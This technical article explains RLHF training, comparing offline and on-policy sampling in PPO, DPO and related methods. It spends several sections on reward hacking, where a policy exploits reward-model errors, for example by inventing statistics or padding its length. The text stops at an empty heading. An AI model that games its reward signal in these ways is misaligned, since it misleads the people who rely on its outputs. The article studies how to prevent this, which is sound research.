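# Offline and on-policy sampling and contrastive rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback

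## What is RLHF, and how can a flawed reward signal spoil it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give the responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from their choices to score any response, and the language model then trains to earn higher scores. OpenAI built InstructGPT this way in 2022, and the method became the standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Its weak point is the score, which only estimates people's preferences from a limited number of judgements. A language model that trains hard enough to raise this score can learn to give bad responses that score well.

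Two proposals aim to make the training more robust. One is to train on a fixed collection of responses, gathered before training starts, instead of on fresh samples from the model as it changes. The other, called contrastive rewards, is to base the reward only on how much better a response is than comparison responses to the same prompt. Each proposal changes a different part of the training pipeline, so this section describes the pipeline first.

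### From human comparisons to a reward model

RLHF begins with a pretrained model, which can continue a text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good responses to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain why developers do not stop at SFT. Good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is seldom one correct response to copy. Most people find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one.

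The second stage collects comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports using about 40 contractors. It used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the comparisons, and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, which needed no human labels. The labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and every pair in a ranking counted as a comparison, so a ranking of nine gave 36.

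To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

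With no gap the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 makes it 73%, and a lead of 3 makes it 95%. The reward model is itself a language model, with a final layer that outputs a single number in place of the next word. Given pairs in which people preferred $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$, it trains to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores on the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the loss, so the comparisons do not determine the zero point of each prompt's scores. InstructGPT's developers set a zero point by shifting all of the reward model's scores by one constant, so that the human demonstrations averaged 0. This shift does not correct offsets that differ from one prompt to the next.

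### Raising the reward while staying close to home

In the third stage the language model becomes a policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning: a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy of the SFT model serves as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

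The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the policy and the reference policy give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely give. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy to the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

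This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, there to make the probabilities add up to 1. A little algebra shows why. For a single prompt the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at its best, zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

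The formula also shows how β affects the optimal policy. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, and their rewards differ by 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the higher-reward response about 2.7 times as often as the other. At β = 0.1, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A large β therefore keeps the policy close to the reference policy, while a small one makes it follow the reward model's ranking almost entirely, even where that ranking is wrong.

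### PPO, DPO and GRPO

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model because there are too many possible responses. Developers approach the optimum in other ways, and three algorithms are relevant here.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic choice. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for simulated robots and Atari games. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the update raises the probability of tokens (words or pieces of words) that led to a better result than expected. The expectation comes from a critic, a second network that predicts the reward still to come; InstructGPT's critic started life as a copy of the reward model. The difference between result and expectation is the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of token $t$. Writing $\rho_t$ for the token's probability under the current policy divided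 by its probability under the policy that wrote it, PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big]$$

With ε = 0.2, once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by 20%, raising it further doesn't increase the objective, which limits how far a single batch can move the policy.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the optimal policy around, so that it expresses the reward through the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Put into the Bradley-Terry model, which compares two responses to the same prompt, this expression loses its awkward $Z(x)$ by subtraction. What remains is a loss that trains the policy straight from the preference pairs.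 Write $s(y) = \beta \log \pi(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for how far the policy has raised the log-probability of a response above the reference policy's, scaled by β. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps PPO's clipping and drops the critic. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, 64 per question in that work, and each response's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

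$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four responses earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Part of the saving is in memory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a developer still has to hold the current policy and the reference policy in memory, but no longer a critic of similar size.

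### Who wrote the responses?

PPO and GRPO learn from responses that the policy has just generated, whereas DPO in its original form learns from stored pairs of responses. The terms for this difference are easy to confuse, so an example helps. Suppose a developer is training an assistant on prompts that include "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" The SFT model is version 0, and the model after *n* updates is version *n*. The next update is number 551, so the current policy is version 550.

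Training is **on-policy** if each update uses responses that the current version of the model has just written, so update 551 learns from the responses of version 550. It is **offline** if all the responses were collected before the first update, whether the initial model, another model or a person wrote them. In **semi-online** training, a copy of the model writes the responses, and the developer replaces that copy with the current model every *s* updates. With *s* = 100, update 551 learns from the responses of version 500. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) used this scheme to run DPO with different values of *s*, where *s* = 1 is fully online.

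**Off-policy** is the widest term. It covers any response that did not come from version 550, so the old advice on file and version 500's advice both count. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use on-policy and off-policy to describe where the responses came from, and online and offline to describe whether the collection keeps growing during training or stays fixed. PPO is a little off-policy because it usually makes several updates on one batch, and the batch is slightly old after the first update. The ratio $\rho_t$ in its objective, an importance weight, is meant to correct for this. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so there was nothing to correct.

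Two papers use the phrase "offline sampling" for different things. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), it is the first step of the method. In the example, version 0 would write several pieces of carpet advice before training starts, and the reward model would score them. The method uses those scores only for comparison, subtracting their average from the reward of each new response. The policy still learns from responses that its current version writes, through ordinary PPO. In *DeepSeekMath*, "offline sampling" means training on responses that the initial SFT model wrote.

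### Noise, offsets and bias

A reward model can be wrong in more than one way, and the differences decide which remedies have a chance.

*Random label noise* comes from the people who compare responses. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and even a careful labeller sometimes chooses the worse response. These errors have no consistent direction, so collecting more comparisons helps to average them out. With finite data some noise stays in the scores, and training then favours responses that score well partly because of quality and partly because of noise. In the simplest case, the learned score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The real gain is then a fixed fraction of the apparent gain, equal to the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of the apparent gain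 is real, and true quality keeps rising as the score does.

A *prompt offset* shifts every score on a prompt by the same amount. Suppose the reward model rates all advice about carpets 3 points too high. The Bradley-Terry loss does not change, for the reason given above. The optimal policy does not change either, since the extra factor $e^{3/\beta}$ multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove both facts for any shift that depends on the prompt alone. An offset can still disrupt training before the policy reaches the optimum. Unless a baseline is subtracted, all sampled carpet advice gets a high score, and the updates raise the probability of whichever responses were sampled. These updates balance out only over many samples. Rafailov and colleagues identify the resulting high variance as a source of instability in PPO-style training.

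A *systematic bias* rewards some feature other than quality. Length is the usual example. If people tend to prefer longer responses in the training comparisons because those responses tend to contain more, the reward model can learn that longer is better and apply that rule far beyond the lengths in the training data. If it adds half a point for every extra 100 words, then by the formula for the optimal policy at β = 0.1, a response that is 100 words longer and no better becomes $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as likely relative to its shorter rival. More sampling does not help, because the error has the same sign every time.

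### Reward hacking, measured

Reward hacking, or overoptimisation, happens when training raises the learned score (the proxy reward) while the quality people care about stalls or falls. It is hard to measure with human judges because plotting a reliable curve takes a huge number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first charted it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model in place of human judges. They treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality, or gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, keeping a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked both scores.

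They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with the KL penalty switched off in nearly all runs. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which involves no training: the policy writes *n* responses and the proxy picks its favourite. In both cases the gold reward first climbed and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the proxy reward went on rising. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance travelled, simple curves fitted the gold reward:

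$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here *a* sets how steeply quality improves at first, and *b* sets how strongly the losses build up. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and the second at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

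Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one and peaked at almost the same KL. Gao and colleagues attributed part of the shortfall to noise, which reduces the gains, and the decline in quality to policies moving outside the range on which the proxy had trained, as in the length example. The experiment did not directly test their interpretation, but the interpretation is plausible because independent noise of the kind described above could never lower quality.

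When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, they found that it did not improve the gold reward for a policy that had moved a given distance. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner, much as ending the run early would. They warned that this finding might be sensitive to their settings. They also predicted from their formula that collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model *k* times along the way should raise the final gold reward by $b\,d \log k$, but left this for others to check.

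The experiment used GPT-3-era models in a single environment, with a reward model in place of human beings, so it did not measure any gap between what labellers choose and what people really want. The general picture has held up. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and examined how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. Its theory puts the safe KL budget near the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The experiments ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and by that rule this 500-fold increase in data allows only about 6 more units of KL.

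The best achievable gold reward grew roughly with the square root of that logarithm. For the smallest proxy, this curve fit with an $R^2$ of 0.992, but a plain logarithm fit almost as well (0.990), so the slow growth is better established than the exact curve. The trend held when simulated labelling noise flipped 33.6% of the labels. Aouad and colleagues measured what a proxy can support by selecting and reweighting ready-made responses. They did not train a policy, so it remains open how PPO would perform with the same proxy.

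Dropping the explicit reward model does not avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO-type methods.

### What "stable" can mean

Papers on RLHF often promise more stable training, and the word covers at least three properties.

Stable training sometimes means that updates are moderate in size, performance doesn't suddenly collapse, and results are similar from one run to the next. PPO's clipping is meant to achieve this. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the updates, mostly because of a very low score on one task.

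"Stable" can also mean that the policy stays close to the reference policy, which KL measures and β controls. Or it can mean that real quality doesn't fall as the proxy reward rises, despite errors in that reward. Testing this requires a gold reward or human judges, because the training curves look fine even when real quality falls.

A method can have one of these properties without the others. Proxy reward may rise smoothly throughout a run, even after gold reward has peaked and started to fall. A heavy KL penalty limits drift from the reference policy, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it did not make a given amount of drift any safer. The properties can also affect one another in ways that are hard to predict. PPO limits the size of each update to keep training smooth, which also slows drift from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues noticed that this indirect limit seemed to cause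 less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty did, and wrote that they did not know why.

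## Why might training on fixed responses be more stable?

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model learns from judgements of one set of responses, usually the SFT model's. As PPO changes the policy, the reward model scores responses that are less and less like those. The main argument for fixed responses is that they prevent the reward model's errors on these new responses from pushing the policy even further away.

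### How on-policy training can amplify an error

Suppose that, for the assistant that gives carpet advice, 1 in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses contains an invented statistic. Ten thousand comparisons contain 20,000 responses, of which about two have this flaw, so the reward model has little chance to learn what people think of it. Suppose also that every response deserves a score of 0, and that the reward model scores them all correctly except those with invented statistics, which it scores at 1. Its squared error, averaged over the reference policy's responses, is 0.0001, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal a problem.

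On-policy training amplifies this small error. Whenever a sampled response contains an invented statistic, it outscores its rivals, and the update makes invented statistics more likely. The next batch contains more of them, and each response with one receives the same undeserved point. Once their odds have risen by a factor of 148, about 15 responses in every 1,000 contain an invented statistic. If training reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective at β = 0.1, the share is 69%. The reward model receives no new human judgements during training, so nothing corrects its error.

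Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in their work on DPO-type methods, describe this as one of two prevailing explanations for reward hacking. Measured declines in reward-model accuracy during online training are consistent with it. The other explanation is systematic bias, which fixing the responses does not correct, because a reward model that favours length also overrates the long responses in a stored dataset.

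Training on fixed responses does help with the first problem. If the developer collects all the responses before training, invented statistics remain 1 in 10,000 of the training data however much the policy changes. The developer can also read the data, remove bad responses and check the scores before the first update. Training becomes a form of supervised learning, in which the model fits the same texts throughout, without a critic or the slow generation of new responses. Removing these components mainly saves computation, but it also helps stability because each one adds settings that the developer can get wrong.

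### From stored conversations to offline alignment

Training on fixed responses predates today's assistants. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained dialogue models on a fixed batch of conversations with people, without exploration. Because the conversations were already recorded, the researchers could define several reward functions afterwards and train on each. They then tested the models in live conversations with people and found significant improvements over earlier methods of learning from a fixed batch.

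Jaques and colleagues started from the observation that most deep reinforcement learning systems learn poorly from another policy's data, especially when they cannot explore. Part of their solution was to treat uncertain value estimates cautiously. They used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to gauge how uncertain each estimate was, and then trained towards a lower bound on the value.

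Four years later, in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) argued for training language models offline explicitly on grounds of stability. They argued that PPO is sensitive to the random seed, the KL penalty, the learning rate and the batch size, and that bad settings can make the policy collapse. PPO also needs four models (the policy, the critic, the reference policy and the reward model), which at large scale run on separate machines and exchange data throughout training.

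Their alternative starts with about 100,000 existing responses, taken from the supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling data. The reward model scores each response once, and the developer rescales the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Hu and colleagues tried three ways of using the rescaled score $R$.

*Filtering alignment* trains the model to imitate only the responses with $R > 0$. *Reward-weighted regression* uses every response but multiplies each one's loss by $\exp(R/5)$. Most scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5, so a response near the top of that range counted only about 2.7 times as much as one near the bottom. *Conditional alignment* also uses every response, but writes its score into the prompt so that the model learns what a response with a given score looks like. Developers then ask for a score of 5.0 when they use the model. When the researchers instead asked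 for −5.0 on a question about time management, the same model replied about Python code and differential equations.

The experiments compared the three methods with PPO and plain SFT, using 8-billion-parameter models and 160 test prompts. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 10.

| Model | GPT-4 rating | A100 GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional alignment | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |
| SFT only | 6.45 | – |
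| Filtering alignment | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.62 | 64 |

Human raters also rated conditional alignment as highly as PPO, though they rated filtering higher than SFT. They judged how rich, clear and friendly the responses were, but not whether they were true, so they could have missed an invented statistic.

The saving in computing time is large, even allowing for a PPO system that the researchers had not fully optimised. There is much less evidence that training is more stable. Hu and colleagues say their supervised-style loss makes it so, but they report no repeated runs with different seeds, no count of collapsed runs and no measure of drift from the reference policy. GPT-4 rated the models trained with two of the three offline methods below the SFT model they started from. The researchers also concede that their framework does not address how the model behaves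 on responses unlike those in its data (the out-of-distribution problem in offline learning), and that this could hurt performance in complex scenarios.

### Fixing the data does not fix the policy

These three methods all imitate stored responses. DPO also lowers the probability of rejected responses. Because probabilities add up to 1, other responses must gain whatever probability a rejected response loses, but the preferred response is not necessarily one of them.

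Suppose the dataset has one comparison about the wine stain, in which people preferred "blot it" to "scrub it with hot water". A third response, "pour bleach on it", is not in the data. The table shows the reference policy and three policies that training might produce, with the DPO loss for this comparison at β = 0.1.

| Policy | Blot (preferred) | Scrub (rejected) | Bleach (not in data) | DPO loss | KL from reference |
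|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.564 | 0.78 |
| Policy 2 | 57% | 29% | 14% | 0.564 | 0.75 |
| Policy 3 | 6% | 3% | 91% | 0.564 | 1.88 |

The DPO loss depends only on how the ratio of blotting to scrubbing has changed. That ratio has risen sixteenfold in all three policies, from 1:8 to 2:1, so the loss is the same. Yet Policy 3 recommends bleach nine times out of ten and gives the preferred response less often than before. The KL penalty in the original RLHF objective would distinguish these policies, but the DPO loss does not because it evaluates the policy only on the two stored responses.

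The policy that training reaches depends on the model. If each response had its own adjustable parameter, gradient descent would raise the one for blotting, lower the one for scrubbing and leave the one for bleach unchanged, which would produce Policy 2. Bleach would still gain 4 percentage points, because the rejected response was common and lost much of its probability. In a real network the responses share parameters, so updates on the stored pair also change the parameters that determine the probability of bleach, and can raise or lower that probability. Training only to imitate the preferred response carries less of this risk, because that loss is lowest when blotting has a probability of 1.

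Rafailov and colleagues prove this more generally. A preference dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible responses, and under fairly weak conditions, infinitely many policies that assign probability to unseen responses minimise the loss. Contradictory labels are enough to create the problem. If one person prefers the first of two responses and another prefers the second, a policy that splits its answers evenly between them minimises the loss, but a policy that gives neither also minimises it in the limit.

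They also observed this in a small simulation. A recurrent network learned to choose paths through a branching tree, first by imitating three example paths and then from a single preference between two of them. DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, moved substantial probability onto paths outside the data, and the probability of the two paths in the preference could fall sharply. Repeated DPO runs gave noisy and differing results, which is a kind of instability.

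### Overoptimisation without a reward model

In the larger experiment, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether this problem occurs in real language models. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 stored comparisons. They ran DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each, for one pass through the data. The gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, on 256 held-out posts.

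With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. At the looser KL settings, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model declined almost immediately. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between preferred and rejected responses instead of an ever wider one, declined least, with little or no decline at the largest size. Correcting for length changed the results but did not remove the decline. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO described the win rates well, though a simple quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ fitted about equally well.

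The most awkward result for developers is that neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking stored pairs was strongly related to the win rate. The summaries can get worse while both measures look good. The experiment had no on-policy arm, so it doesn't show whether overoptimisation is worse with offline or on-policy training, but it does show that a fixed dataset doesn't prevent overoptimisation by itself.

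Moving probability towards unseen responses can help, because the best response may be missing from the data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, simulated 100 responses whose true rewards depended on 16 shared features, and trained a model with DPO on 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them. DPO lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. They then simulated 500 responses with no shared features, so that learning about one gave no information about another. DPO still raised the average probability of the half it had no data on, however good or bad those responses were. The movement can therefore be relied on to help only when the model generalises correctly from the stored pairs.

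Losses of this type can also make the policy worse on prompts where it needed no change. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that if a DPO-type loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference policy was weak, it must move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference policy was already ideal. Their ideal policy gives responses in proportion to people's preferences. Suppose people prefer one response to another 60% of the time and the reference policy already gives the two in that proportion. Fitting the comparisons with DPO at β = 0.1 pushes the split to about 99 to 1. Fresh samples would not prevent this, because the KL-penalised objective has the same optimum.

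### How much the data must cover

Whether a fixed dataset can support good training depends on its coverage. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well responses from the reference policy cover another policy π by

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The coefficient is 1 when the two policies match. If π always gives a response that the reference policy gives once in 1,000 tries, the coefficient is 1,000. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to this coefficient, so it depends heavily on which policy the data have to cover.

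A method that maximizes the learned reward without allowing for its errors generally needs data that cover every candidate policy, because any candidate's high score might come from such an error. This is impossible in practice for language models, because some candidate policies always give a response that the reference policy almost never gives. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half under the reference policy, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Other methods need data that cover only one good policy. They are guaranteed to do about as well as any policy that the data cover well, and never much worse than the reference policy.

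The usual way to get the better guarantee is pessimism, which means assuming low value wherever there is little data. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study rewards that are a weighted sum of $d$ known features. They show that however many comparisons the developer collects, there are problems on which a policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average. A rarely compared response can win by luck and get an inflated estimate, and picking the maximum favours such responses. The pessimistic version discounts responses that are rare in the data. Under the same coverage assumption, its shortfall shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{(d + \log(1/\delta))/n}$ for $n$ comparisons, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

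Huang and colleagues argue that the ordinary KL penalty is too weak to supply enough pessimism, although Zhu and colleagues suggested that regularisation like InstructGPT's could play this role. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the KL-optimal policy can raise the probability of a response by a factor of up to about $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$. Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, and this lowers the limit to roughly $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$. In the example of the invented statistics, the KL penalty alone let their share grow from 0.01% to 69%. With the extra penalty and the same β, it reaches only 0.09%. However, the extra penalty would also keep an excellent but rare response rare.

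Putting this penalty into DPO takes a small change. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio $z = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, chi-squared preference optimisation uses

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

and limits how large the gap between the two responses can count. For the wine stain, the new loss is 0.36 for Policy 1, 0.37 for Policy 2 and 0.54 for Policy 3. It no longer treats the bleach policy as equal to the others, because it rewards a real rise in the probability of blotting as well as a fall in that of scrubbing.

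With $n$ comparisons and a well-chosen β, the shortfall against any comparison policy $\pi^*$ is at most of the order

$$V_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $V_{\max}$ limits the size of the rewards that they imply. Only the coverage of $\pi^*$ appears, which is the point of the method. The exponential factor is less comforting, since it is already about 22,000 at $R_{\max} = 5$. The best β also depends on how well the data cover $\pi^*$, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from the data. They show as well that a popular simpler remedy, adding an imitation term to DPO, does not give the same guarantee without a convexity assumption that language models fail to meet. Pessimism can also come from shifting the baseline in some off-policy methods.

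### What fresh samples add, even without new labels

On-policy sampling has caused the problems described so far, but Song and colleagues find that it also has a protective effect. They compare DPO with on-policy reinforcement learning when both learn from the same stored comparisons, and prove that DPO needs the stronger kind of coverage, in which the reference policy gives every possible response some minimum probability. Their proof uses three responses, one of which the reference policy never gives. A DPO policy can match the true rewards closely on the other two and still put probability on the third, which makes its KL divergence infinite.

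On-policy training avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. If the policy starts recommending bleach, those responses appear in the samples and the penalty applies to them. As long as the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$, so the data need to cover only policies within that bound.

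The KL limit offers only weak protection. With scores up to 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20, and the policy that invents statistics 69% of the time is well within it, with a KL divergence of 5.7. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can stay within a KL limit and still make some responses exponentially more likely. Offline training can shift probability to responses that nobody has scored, and on-policy training can shift it to responses with mistakenly high scores.

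"The Importance of Online Data: Understanding Preference Fine-tuning via Coverage" tested the role of the KL penalty by adding one to DPO, computed on fresh responses that needed no labels or scores. On Reddit summaries, averaged over three seeds, the penalty raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's GPT-4 win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered its KL divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4% and the divergence fell from 45 to 27. DPO with the penalty still had a lower win rate than PPO, so controlling drift does not account for all the benefits of on-policy training.

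### When fresh responses come with fresh judgements

The feedback loop arises only when the reward model stays frozen while the policy changes. If people or a reliable annotator also judge the new responses, the policy's changes can help. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO in which the current policy writes pairs of responses, an annotator compares them, and the policy trains on those comparisons before writing the next batch. If the batches are large enough, each update brings the policy closer to the target, so its responses cover the target better. This makes the next batch more informative and reduces the error after the next update.

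In theory, on-policy DPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ to bring the error down to ε, whereas any method that learns only from comparisons of the initial policy's responses needs a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. At ε = 0.01 the two factors are 4.6 and 10,000, each multiplied by the same coverage term. The slower rate also applies to PPO with a frozen reward model, because its only information about people's preferences comes from comparisons of the initial policy's responses, and generating more text doesn't add any.

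Kim and colleagues' result is for an idealised case, in which the annotator's choices follow the true preferences exactly and policies depend in a simple way on a fixed set of features. They note that repeated training on one AI annotator's judgements can lead to overfitting, which would bring back the loop with the annotator in place of the reward model. They also show that two rounds are enough if the algorithm works out before training which pairs would be most informative to compare.

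### A fixed dataset keeps its labelling errors

Fixed responses usually come with fixed labels. If people chose the worse response in some pairs, the model trains on those mistakes, and no later labels correct them. Ordinary PPO has the same weakness indirectly, since its reward model also learned from stored labels. Filtering by score doesn't reliably find the mistakes either, because the reward model that assigns the scores may have learned from the same wrong labels.

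Random labeling mistakes partly cancel out, but deliberate ones may not. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study offline DPO when up to $K$ of $N$ labels are wrong, in whatever pattern does the most harm. For simple log-linear policies, reversing a label shifts that pair's contribution to the update by a fixed amount, regardless of the model's current state. Before training begins, a developer can therefore calculate how much damage each label could do, without knowing which labels are wrong.

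They propose either dropping the $K$ pairs with the greatest potential effect or giving them less weight. They then prove limits on how much the average update, and under further assumptions the trained policy, can differ from what clean data would have produced. However, the most influential pairs are often correct, and removing them biases training even when every label is right.

The proof does not show that dropping pairs works better than keeping them all. For plain DPO, the same property limits the shift in the average update to the sum of the $K$ largest potential effects divided by $N$. This limit is no larger than the general one that Yang and colleagues derive for the trimmed version. In their experiments, dropping pairs helped most when the wrong labels were concentrated among the most influential pairs.

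## Which does better in controlled comparisons, fixed or on-policy responses?

In most controlled comparisons since 2024, language models trained on their own recent responses did better than those trained on a fixed dataset. Weak models are the main exception, because their own responses are often too poor to learn much from. The experiments also suggest that the responses do not have to be completely fresh, and that a fixed dataset tends to work better when it resembles what the model would write.

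### PPO against DPO

The first comparisons were between on-policy PPO and DPO trained on stored pairs. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested both on tasks from dialogue to competitive programming, and PPO did better on all of them. PPO needed careful settings to achieve this, including large batches and a reference policy slowly updated towards the trained one. The paper also proves that, with perfect optimisation, any policy PPO reaches by exploiting a flawed reward model minimises the DPO loss too.

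Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on the same five preference datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, leading by 2.9 points in coding and 2.3 in safety but trailing by 2.5 in truthfulness. The choice of dataset mattered more than the algorithm. DPO averaged 54.7 with one dataset and 61.0 with another.

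In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues found no clear gain from on-policy sampling when the responses that the reward model rated highest were already well represented in the stored data.

PPO and DPO use different sources of responses, but PPO also has a critic, a separate reward model and a different loss. Any of these differences could explain why PPO performs better.

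### One loss, two sources of responses

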